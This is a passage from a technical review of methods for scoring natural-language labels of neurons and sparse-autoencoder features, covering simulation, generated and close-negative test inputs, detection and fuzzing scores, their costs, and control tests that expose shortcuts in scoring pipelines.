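The obvious fix is to test each label on far more texts. *Linear Explanations* did the equivalent for image models, where simulation takes little compute. Its simulator is SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image, and the test covers the neuron's whole range of activations. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) scored labels in the same way on all 10,000 images in its test set.

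*Linear Explanations* supports this with an experiment on ResNet-50, an image classifier. It set each neuron's activation to zero and measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on every image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. A test based on a few of the strongest images would miss nearly all of the neuron's effect. These figures probably don't apply to SAE features, which are inactive on almost all tokens, but weak activations could matter there too.

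With text, random sampling is an expensive way to test a label on a rare case such as "2001", and writing a few sentences about 2001 is much cheaper. If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", a tester needs about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. At EleutherAI's 2024 price per text, that costs nearly $3 per label, or about $46,000 for a small dictionary of 16,384 features. Even then, a single "2001" would barely lower the score if the test contained many more cases of "2000".

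Simulation scores are still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), which labels polysemantic neurons, defines a label's faithfulness as the correlation between simulated and true activations on texts not used to produce the label. This definition is reasonable if those texts are numerous and varied, but with a small or lopsided set, a half-wrong label like "2000 and 2001" could still count as faithful.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that simulation scores are highly unstable between random draws of texts. They measured this with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features. A value above 0.75 counts as good. When they reworded the labels but kept the test texts fixed, the correlation was 0.86 for features in Pythia-160M and 0.93 for those in the larger Apertus-8B. When they drew a new random set of activating texts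 instead, the values fell to −0.02 and −0.05, effectively zero. Each new draw could change the label as well as the test, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the scorer.

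## Testing labels on newly written and newly found inputs

Random texts from a corpus seldom contain the cases that would expose a bad label, so testers have to look for them. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 for OpenAI's neuron labels, in an audit that also included interventions on the neurons. They had a language model write new sentences that fit each label, to find cases where the label predicts an activation that doesn't happen. They also searched a corpus for text that activates the neuron, to find cases the label doesn't cover.

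### From a label to test sentences

Huang and colleagues treat a label as standing for a set of strings. For example, "color-related words" stands for "green", "violet", "magenta" and so on. They test a small sample of the set.

To get the sample, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the label and asked for 20 words or short phrases that fit. For a label about words expressing appreciation, importance or overlooking, the list included "grateful", "cherish", "neglect" and "forgive". GPT-3.5 then wrote a sentence containing each item. The researchers ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation on the item, taking the highest value if the item was several tokens long. They counted any value above zero as firing.

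For the other half of the test, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activate the neuron, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which sequences fit the label. In one sample prompt, they listed 20 words, including "silver", "phoenix", "narrow" and "grandchildren", and asked which are related to colour. GPT-3.5 picked five. If a neuron with that label fires on the other fifteen words, each of them counts as an omission.

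Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% of them valid. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, because GPT-3.5 takes tokens as input rather than individual letters, and for those labels they used a pattern-matching program instead. They removed wrong or ambiguous sentences, which favors vague labels.

### What the audit found

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. On average, then, a neuron did not activate on over a third of the strings its label covers, and half of the strings that activated it were outside the label. When they paired labels with neurons at random, F1 was 0.00. The labels therefore contain information about their neurons, but not enough to rely on.

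These are three of their examples:

| Label | Fires, as predicted | Silent, though the label fits | Fires, though the label doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color-related words | "violet and pink" | "magenta" | "opened" |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | "revamp" |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | "doorknob" |

Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with omissions and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the label describes. One of these labels was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote sentences with words such as "negligible" and "trivial", then replaced each word with its opposite, such as "drastic" or "momentous". The activations were similar in both versions, so the neuron seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, while the label mentions only small ones.

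A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". It missed only days that didn't follow "on". A better label might have fixed both errors. But most of the inputs that activated a neuron and weren't covered by its label were unrelated to the label, though they often formed a coherent group of their own.

Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had an average precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

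### Adding more neurons

A label may describe a group of neurons better than it describes a single neuron. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant, to tell strings that fit a label from strings that don't. The probe used the neurons whose own labels were closest in meaning to the label under test. They compared this probe with one trained on randomly chosen neurons from a layer.

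| Neurons used | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

F1 rises with the number of neurons, but the advantage of choosing them by label almost disappears. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger groups already contain most of the relevant neurons. Because 16 random neurons with some training do nearly as well as 16 chosen by their labels, the F1 of 0.73 is poor evidence for the labels. It also isn't very high, since answering yes every time gives 0.67 if half of the test strings fit the label.

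### How well the numbers hold up

Huang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.1 between a label's F1 and its simulation score. Every label in the sample had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and a narrow range weakens any correlation, so this result doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless. If the correlation across all labels were 0.6, and scores in the sample varied a quarter as much as scores in general, the standard formula for a restricted range would give a correlation of about 0.18 in the sample. With 300 labels, the margin of error is about ±0.11, so −0.1 is still surprisingly low, but many of the differences among scores between 0.8 and 1.0 may be noise from tests on only ten texts.

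The correlation shows that, among labels that already score well, a higher score isn't a sign of a more faithful label. Huang and colleagues tested no low-scoring labels, so their results don't show whether labels that score 0.8 are better than labels that score 0.2.

Another objection is that the test counts a neuron as firing even when its activation is barely above zero. This could make recall look worse than it is, since a higher threshold would exclude weak activations on unrelated words. But a higher threshold can't improve precision, because it can only turn hits into misses, so 0.64 is the best precision these labels could get at any threshold from zero upwards. Omitting "drastic" and "momentous" would also still be an error, because the neuron responds strongly to those words.

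Recall is also less reliable because it depends on which activating sentences the tester includes. To estimate the share of the neuron's activations in ordinary text that the label covers, a tester would need to sample those activations in proportion to how often they occur.

Precision has a similar problem, because each string on GPT-3.5's list counts equally. In ordinary text, days of the week often follow "on", so the "days of the week" neuron may fire on more of them than it did in sentences written for the test. This difference matters to someone reading a dashboard of web text, but equal weighting is more useful to someone who wants to use the neuron to detect days of the week wherever they appear.

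The audit also covers only one model, from 2019, whose neurons GPT-4 labelled in 2023. Huang and colleagues warn against extending the results directly to other architectures. I expect the exact figures to change with the model, the labels and the test sentences.

None of them is needed to conclude that a label can score above 0.8 and still be wrong about a large share of new inputs.

### A test with a lower pass mark

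Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea on newer models. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a label and asked for five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. They took the unit's highest activation in each sentence and averaged these values within each group. The label passes if the average is higher, by any amount, for the sentences that should activate the unit.

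This is a much weaker requirement than high precision. Suppose a feature fires on flamingos and nothing else, and its label is "animals". If one of the five animal sentences mentions a flamingo and the neutral sentences don't, the label passes with a precision of 0.2. If a feature fires on a fifth of the inputs its label covers and never on neutral sentences, the label has a 67% chance of passing. If it fires on half of them, the chance is 97%. The test also barely checks for omissions, because nobody searches for other texts that activate the feature.

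Among MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of labels written from the strongest activations passed. But a label with no connection to its neuron would pass about half the time, because a neuron's activation varies continuously and the two averages almost never tie. Allowing for that, the pass rate suggests that about 71% of the labels have some connection to their neurons.

For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), the best combined labelling methods reached about 67%. An SAE feature is inactive on most sentences, so an unrelated label usually produces two averages of zero and fails the test. The 67% figure therefore doesn't mean that the SAE labels were worse.

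### Separate scores for separate failures

A single pass or fail also hides what is wrong with a label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each label four scores instead. One of them, which they call faithfulness, comes from steering the model. The other three concern inputs:

- *Clarity* tests whether a language model can use the label to write sentences that activate the unit more than random natural texts do.
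- *Responsiveness* uses only natural texts, drawn from various levels of activation. A language model rates whether each text fits the label, and the score measures how well the activations separate texts that fit from texts that don't.
- *Purity* uses the same rated texts, but measures whether the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit.

Clarity and responsiveness both use the formula

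G = |2P − 1|

where P is the probability that a text that fits the label activates the unit more than a text that doesn't. If the activations are unrelated to the label, P is about 0.5 and G is about 0. The absolute value gives credit to labels for neurons that respond with strongly negative activations.

Huang and colleagues had to choose a threshold, but purity averages over every possible one. Suppose four texts are ranked from the strongest activation to the weakest, and all but the third fit the label. At each text that fits, the scorer computes the share of texts so far that fit. The shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.92. If the text that doesn't fit ranks first instead, the average drops to 0.64. A strong activation on a text that doesn't fit therefore lowers the score more than a weak one. Despite its technical name, average precision, this score is closest to what Huang and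 colleagues call recall, because it measures how much of what activates the unit fits the label.

Puri and colleagues tested labels for 1,000 randomly chosen features in one layer of Gemma-2-2b, using dictionaries of two sizes. They compared the labels on Neuronpedia with labels from their own prompts:

| Labels | Dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16K features | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
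| Neuronpedia | 65K features | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Puri and colleagues | 16K features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65K features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is the lowest score in every row. A clarity of 0.29 corresponds to a P of about 0.65, so a sentence written from the label often activates the feature no more than a random text does. For example, one feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity don't reveal the error. Both are high because the natural texts that activate the feature do contain the word. Its clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will usually write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

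*FADE* also helps show whether simulation scores track label quality beyond Huang and colleagues' narrow sample. Puri and colleagues took labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the tenth that had the highest simulation scores to the whole sample. The top tenth was only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and it was worse on purity. A restricted range of scores can't explain this result, because the comparison wasn't limited to high-scoring labels. However, the model that wrote the labels had been trained on labels that did well in simulation, which may have weakened the connection between the score and the label's quality.

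The ratings also contain errors. GPT-4o mini did most of the rating. It agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as not fitting the label, but on only 79% of those that GPT-4o rated as clearly fitting.

### New texts without a label

When a sentence fits a label but does not activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may respond unreliably to what it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these possibilities by leaving out the label. They prompt GPT-4.1-mini with 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask for ten similar new ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. A label that described the examples perfectly and covered nothing broader would have roughly this precision.

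Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features on Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. These are the closest available substitute for precision figures for fairly current SAE features, but they describe the features rather than any published labels. They also leave out difficult features, because a feature had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fire on at least 90% of its examples after Tian and colleagues shortened them. Of 10,000 features sampled from one of the largest SAEs, only 2,061 qualified.

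Some features that seemed easy to interpret were unreliable. Of 1,347 features with automatic interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know where each passage came from, judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

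Tian and colleagues also tried adding automatic labels alongside the examples in the prompt. The new passages were then less likely to activate the features, apparently because some of the labels were too general.

### Generated images

*CoSy* (2024) describes the same kind of test for image models. An image generator makes pictures from a label, and the tester compares a neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of the scores is the probability P from *FADE*, without the conversion to G. *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons, still uses this benchmark. But *LINE* also generates images while it looks for a label, so its labels may have an advantage on a test that uses generated images.

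The comparison is also poor at detecting what a label leaves out. A neuron labeled "snow" might respond equally to snow and to dogs. If 5% of the ordinary photographs contain dogs and none contain snow, P is still about 0.975.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, make a more controlled comparison using pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. They first match SAE features to attributes people have marked in photographs, then check whether the matched features switch on in the pairs when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. This can expose a feature that matches an attribute only because both tend to occur with the same background. Larger dictionaries gave better matches in the photographs, but their features tended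 to respond less well to the controlled changes.

### Human raters who don't see the activations

People can also decide which inputs fit a label. In the usual study, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge how well the label describes them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Raters can't tell whether the label also fits many images that don't activate the neuron.

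The final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations*, appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. Its raters saw a label and 15 images, and selected those that contained what the label described. They didn't know which images activated the neuron. The study computed the correlation between their answers and the neuron's activations.

Doing this for all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost about $600 per label. A random sample would be cheaper but would usually contain hardly any images that fit the label. The study instead used SigLIP, which estimates how well a phrase fits an image, to choose images likely to affect the correlation, and then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With 180 images and three raters per image, this cost $2.16 per label.

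Raters also make mistakes, about 23% of the time by the study's estimate. If only 1% of images fit a label, wrong selections will outnumber right ones by about 30 to 1. The study therefore combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. If the prior probability that an image fits is 5%, two votes for and one against raise it to only 15%, though a majority vote would count the image as fitting. Three votes in favour raise it to 66%.

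The study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, for a total of 1,000 labels. The best method, a one-concept version of *Linear Explanations*, had an average correlation of only 0.21. Two methods based on large language models, which wrote more detailed labels from strong activations, averaged about 0.11 and 0.10.

The 0.21 needs some care, because SigLIP both supplied the prior probabilities and helped choose the winning method's labels. With the same prior for every image, *Beyond Top Activations* reports correlations of 0.13 and 0.10 for that method on the two classifiers. It still came first, but its lead over the runner-up was no longer statistically significant. Rater error lowers all of these figures, but it can't be the only reason they are low, because the same method's correlations were still only 0.24 and 0.30 when SigLIP did all the rating.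 Labels that combined several concepts reached 0.38 and 0.35, which suggests that one concept is often not enough to describe one of these neurons. Labels for SAE features may do better, since those features tend to respond to fewer things, but the study didn't test any.

### Inputs chosen to break a label

None of these tests is very demanding. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label by how demanding its test is. They count a few chosen examples that activate the feature as weak evidence, and correct predictions on unseen texts, including texts that don't activate it, as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires testing the label on counterexamples and texts that almost fit it, and checking that it doesn't fit similar features equally well. By this standard, five neutral sentences about unrelated subjects are an easy test, and swapping "negligible" for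 "drastic" is a harder one.

The survey cites two papers from 2026 that look for difficult cases in SAE features. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* uses adversarial inputs, texts altered on purpose to produce a misleading result. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests features that supposedly represent reasoning. One of its tests inserts words that often accompany reasoning. If "therefore" is enough to activate a feature in a text that contains no reasoning, "logical reasoning" is a bad label for that feature, even if the label fits its usual examples well. Another kind of test paraphrases a text to see whether the feature still responds.

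A feature's failure to fire on a new input counts against a label only if the label implies that the feature should fire. The label "the word 'below'" doesn't imply that the feature should fire on "underneath", but the label "one thing being lower than another" does. Replacing "below" with "underneath" in a sentence can therefore produce a result that supports one label and refutes the other, even though both fit the feature's strongest examples equally well.

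## Scoring a label as a classifier of text

Paulo and colleagues test a label by checking whether a language model can use it to tell corpus passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. The label serves as a yes-or-no classifier, and its score depends on how many passages the model sorts correctly. This is simpler than writing new sentences for every label, which takes work, or simulating an activation for every token, which takes a lot of compute.

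### Why strength matters less for SAE features

Because an SAE feature is off on nearly every token, Paulo and colleagues argue, a predictor could account for most of the variation just by getting on and off right and guessing the feature's average strength whenever it is on. If a rare feature's nonzero activations have mean m and standard deviation s, this predictor explains about

m² / (m² + s²)

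of the variance. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, that is 86%. If the standard deviation is as large as the mean, it is only 50%, so the argument works best for features whose activations are fairly even in strength.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures what a yes-or-no test loses by ignoring activation strength. It uses 80 synthetic features, each with a correct label and a reversed one. Both labels identify the same texts as activating the feature, but they differ on which of those texts activate it more strongly. A score called DAME picked the correct label 42 percentage points more often than yes-or-no detection did, counting ties as half. DAME's accuracy can't exceed 100%, so detection's was at most 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

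For many features, the bigger question is which texts activate them at all. EleutherAI's "don't stop" feature also fires on "won't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad for it, with perfect recall but low precision. The label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but is too narrow, because it misses every activation after "won't". A classification test can penalise both mistakes if it includes passages that expose them.

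### Detection and fuzzing

In *detection*, the scorer is given the label and five passages in random order, and outputs 1 or 0 for each passage. It doesn't have to identify where in the passage the feature fires, so detection misses the position errors that simulation catches.

The scorer also has to decide how strictly to read the label. In one worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end. The sample answer accepts a passage about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard, but rejects one about a defensive end, which is also a football position.

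In *fuzzing*, each passage has some tokens in double angle brackets, and the scorer classifies the passage by whether all of those tokens fit the label. For each feature, EleutherAI's 2024 version used 70 passages that activated it. The brackets marked the activating tokens in 50 of them and randomly chosen non-activating tokens in the other 20. A scorer that approved every passage would be right 71% of the time. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, which would give that scorer 50%.

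The wrongly marked passages have been a weak point. When EleutherAI inspected some features by hand, it found that the scorer completely failed to recognise these passages, possibly because the task was too hard. They can also be too easy. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows that in some test sets a rule that only counts the marks can pick them out.

Fuzzing can miss errors about context. One feature studied by Paulo and colleagues fires on words such as "is" and "is needed", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked words were verbs of this kind. It scored 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because such verbs also occur in many passages that don't activate the feature.

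Locating an activation is also easier in fuzzing than in simulation. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to recognise that the marked text was part of a web address, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues' other two classification scores don't ask the scorer for an answer. *Surprisal* scoring measures whether the label makes a passage easier to predict. A language model computes the probability of the passage x twice, once after reading the label z and once after reading a stock description z₀, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the label's information value for that passage:

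V(x) = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

If a label about banking makes a passage on deposit insurance ten times as probable as the stock description does, V is log 10, or about 2.3. The label's score is the probability that a random activating passage has a higher V than a random inactive one. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for a useless label.

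A passage has many tokens, but a label may help predict only one or two of them. For a feature that fires on a common word, the effect on V could be small compared with chance differences between passages. Paulo and colleagues think their version of surprisal scoring has room for improvement.

*Embedding* scoring treats the label as a search query. A model with 400 million parameters turns the label and each passage into vectors and measures the angle between them. The score is the probability that a random activating passage is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. Using a model with 7 billion parameters instead didn't significantly improve the scores.

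Embedding scoring works best when the feature responds to the topic of a passage. One feature fires on "plus" in sentences about installation costs, potato bread and a comic-book artist. Its label, about logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, since the sentences have little in common with a description of grammar. Another feature's label described words for direction, movement or progression. It scored 0.74 on embedding because most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but only 0.04 on simulation because the simulator repeatedly predicted activation on the wrong words.

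### Cost and agreement with people

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' prices for scoring 100,000 labels on 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B for everything except embedding. They didn't price surprisal. The table also gives rank correlations with human ratings and with simulation scores.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 labels | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
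| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Surprisal | – | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | $3,600 | 0.60 | – |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | 0.60 | – |

The real price gap between simulation and detection may be larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same labels higher simulation scores than Llama did, but similar fuzzing and detection scores. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection with Llama to that of simulation with Claude. Claude would have to simulate token by token, because its provider doesn't offer the probabilities that the faster method needs. This would cost $219,100, over 370 times as much as detection with Llama. A scorer can also be too small, as Llama 3.1 8B gave the same labels a median of 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 from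 the 70B model.

The human correlations come from 81 labels and 700 passages. With so few labels, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the ranking of fuzzing, simulation and detection is uncertain, though their lead over surprisal and embedding is more convincing.

The raters saw a label with a passage and chose one of four options, from a label "not related to the text" to one that describes the activation of the tokens. That question makes sense mainly for passages where the feature fires, so the correlations are better evidence of agreement about which labels are plausible than about which are faithful.

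People and models agree more closely when they do the same task. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, showed both five passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to pick out the one that didn't, without giving them a label. Across 105 features, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.83. This supports using a model in place of human raters, but it can't show whether any particular label is right.

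Fuzzing scores agree best with human judgments, but they are sensitive to a label's wording. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded labels, the intraclass correlation for detection was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other, but for fuzzing it was only 0.24 and 0.27. They advise against relying on fuzzing alone. With new draws of activating passages, the intraclass correlation was no higher than 0.35 for either score.

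### What 90% accuracy means for a rare feature

Suppose a label leads to the right answer on 90% of active texts and 90% of inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90, which looks good. But suppose the feature is active in only 1 text in 10,000. In a million ordinary texts, the counts would be:

| | Texts | Texts where the label predicts activation |
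|---|---|---|
| Active | 100 | 90 |
| Inactive | 999,900 | 99,990 |

The label predicts 100,080 activations and 90 of them happen, so only about 1 in 1,100 of its positive predictions is correct. This is arithmetic, and nobody measured it on a real label, but the same calculation applies to any test with more active texts than ordinary text contains. If r is the label's recall, e is the share of inactive texts it wrongly accepts and q is the share of all texts that are active, then

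precision = rq / (rq + e(1 − q))

The value of q is 0.5 on the balanced test and 0.0001 in ordinary text. For even half of the positive predictions in ordinary text to be right, e would have to be about 0.009%, or one mistake in 11,000 inactive texts.

A test with 100 inactive passages can't measure an error rate that low. Even if the scorer rejects all 100 correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and precision could then be as low as 1 in 300. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take around 30,000 random inactive passages, all rejected correctly. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection, scoring that many would cost about $1.76 per label, or nearly $29,000 for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The scorer would also have to make almost no mistakes, because its misreadings count against the label.

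Oikarinen and colleagues show that the choice of scoring formula can hide the same problem. They took labels that fit their neurons and doubled the number of inputs each label covered by adding random inputs. For a unit active on 1 input in 10,000, this change halves a perfect label's precision but lowers its balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.99995. On real neurons, balanced accuracy dropped by more than 0.001 for only 54% of neurons and AUROC for 59%, compared with 99.8% for F1. For units active on more than 10% of inputs, nearly all the formulas they tried could detect the change.

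Switching to F1 doesn't help if the test still contains equal numbers of active and inactive texts. In the example above, F1 is 0.90 on the balanced test and about 0.002 on the million texts.

A balanced test may be good enough for choosing the better of two labels for a feature. But someone who sees a feature labeled "medical advice" and expects it to fire whenever a model gives medical advice is relying on the label's precision.

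### Why random inactive passages are easy

The 90% example assumes that the label's mistakes are spread over ordinary text, so a test would include some. But many broad labels are wrong only about a small set of passages, like those containing "2001" in the simulation example.

Suppose 5 passages in 10,000 contain "stop" and the "don't stop" feature fires on one of the five. The label "the word stop" then has a precision of 0.2. A random sample of 100 inactive passages has a 96% chance of not containing "stop" at all, so the label will usually get a perfect detection score. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect it to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

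The table below shows how three labels for this feature would score if the test used close negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble the active ones. It assumes a scorer that follows each label exactly. Of the 100 active passages, 60 contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop". The 100 close negatives all contain "stop" after some other word.

| Label | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, half close negatives | Accuracy, all close negatives |
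|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The broad label scores as well as the correct one and better than the narrow one when the negatives are random. With close negatives, the broad label's score falls to chance, while the other two scores stay the same.

### Finding passages that nearly fit

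In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose inactive sentences by similarity instead of at random. They report that these close negatives are more effective at proving labels wrong and show that existing labelling methods tend to produce labels that are too broad. Broad labels' scores therefore fall the most, as in the table. Ma and colleagues also developed a method for refining labels step by step.

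The measure of similarity affects which mistakes can be found with the test. A search for sentences close in meaning to "don't stop" might return "never give up", which the label "the word stop" correctly excludes. The label would pass, although "the bus stop is closed" would have revealed its error. For a feature that responds to a topic, sentences that share a word could instead be easier to classify correctly than sentences that share a subject.

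Close negatives can also come from text that activates a similar feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked at 722 hand-labelled features and found that 101 shared the label "plural nouns". A detection test with random negatives could give the label a high score for all 101. McCann proposes a test that pairs a passage activating only the feature in question with a passage activating only a similar feature, and checks whether the scorer rates the label as a better fit for the first passage. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5.

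EleutherAI had already tried using similar features in 2024, but its version didn't fully account for features that fire on the same text. McCann's pairs avoid this by requiring that only one of the two features is active in each passage. The suggested settings, eight similar features with four pairs each, need 64 judgements per label, fewer than the 100 passages on which Paulo and colleagues base their cost estimate for detection. McCann proposes the test but doesn't run it, so how far the scores of real labels would fall is unknown.

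People can do well on close negatives when the labels are good. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a test in which three annotators read a label and two texts with similar meanings, then chose which text activates the feature. With labels from *SAEExplainer*'s own method, they were right for 43.67 of 50 features on average, more than with any other labelling method in the comparison. Guessing would give 25. But one of the two texts always activates the feature, so even a high score doesn't measure the label's precision in ordinary text.

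Close negatives can also lower a label's score unfairly. Tian and colleagues found features that fail to fire on some passages that people can't distinguish from the features' real examples. If such a passage is used as a negative, the scorer will probably mark it as fitting the label, and the label's score will drop because of a gap in the feature. Reading the passages that the scorer got wrong can help to show whether the label or the feature is at fault. An error on "bus stop" suggests that the label is missing a condition, while an error on another "don't stop" suggests a gap in the feature.

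## Control tests for the scores themselves

A high score may come from a faithful label or from the way the test was built. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one thing at a time and scoring again. For example, if the score stays high after they remove the label, the score isn't evidence about the label.

### Scoring without the label

In fuzzing, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen asked how well a rule could do this without using the label or the words of the passage. Chen used fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. The language models' average balanced accuracy was 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marks in each passage reached 0.969.

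The rule works because the pipeline's code marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. An inactive passage has no activations, so the code marks tokens at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average counts every token with an activation above zero, including those too weak to be marked. Inactive passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

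Suppose every activating passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. The code marks only the first, because the other two fall below the threshold of 3. But it marks three tokens in every inactive passage. Anyone who noticed this could get every passage right by answering "yes" to one mark and "no" to three.

The 0.969 score depends on inside information, because Chen gave the rule the number of marks that inactive passages receive. A rule that lacks this information and answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in each test reached 0.905. Chen then tried that rule, unchanged, on 500 new features, where it reached 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of tests for a Gemma model, the rule's lead was too uncertain to show that it did better.

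Other test sets have similar cues. By default, the current version of EleutherAI's labelling software marks the 25th token of every inactive passage, so a rule that checks only that token reaches 0.978. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. A "simulator" that always predicts activation only on the ninth token gets an average correlation of 0.73.

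### Finding the text or finding the token

OpenAI's simulation score gives credit both for picking out the strongly activating texts and for finding the right tokens within them. Chen uses a standard formula to separate the two:

r = r_within √(1 − ηₐ²) √(1 − ηₛ²) + r_between ηₐ ηₛ

Here r_between is the correlation between the texts' average true activations and their average predicted activations. The correlation r_within compares the true and predicted activations of individual tokens, after subtracting each text's average true activation from its true values and its average predicted activation from its predicted values. ηₐ² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and ηₛ² is the same share for the predictions.

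In an example with two texts of four tokens each, the unit's activation is 8 on one token of the first text and 0 on every other token. Someone who knows only each text's average activation would predict 2 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second. These predictions don't vary within a text, so ηₛ is 1 and the first term is 0. The correlation is therefore ηₐ, which is 0.38 here. No prediction that gives every token in a text the same value can have a higher correlation.

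For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, this ceiling averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations from the labels averaged 0.160. Predicting activations from the true averages isn't practical, because calculating those averages requires the activations themselves. But a much cruder rule also beat GPT-4, with an average of 0.227. It predicts 1 for every token in a neuron's five strongest texts, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 for the rest. GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it couldn't have used this rule.

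An average of 0.160 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could locate activations from the labels. Finding the right texts still deserves credit, since a label like "recipes" may be true and useful even if it doesn't identify the token. A neuron with a score of 0.8 is a different case, because a score above that neuron's ceiling for finding the right texts alone must come partly from finding the right tokens.

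### What happens without the cues

Chen tested whether language models use this shortcut by giving each inactive passage the same pattern of marks as an activating passage of the same length. The counting rule's accuracy fell from 0.969 to 0.499, which is chance. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, which produced some of the stored scores, changed by only −0.001 between the two versions of the passages (margin of error about 0.004), so Llama wasn't relying on the marks.

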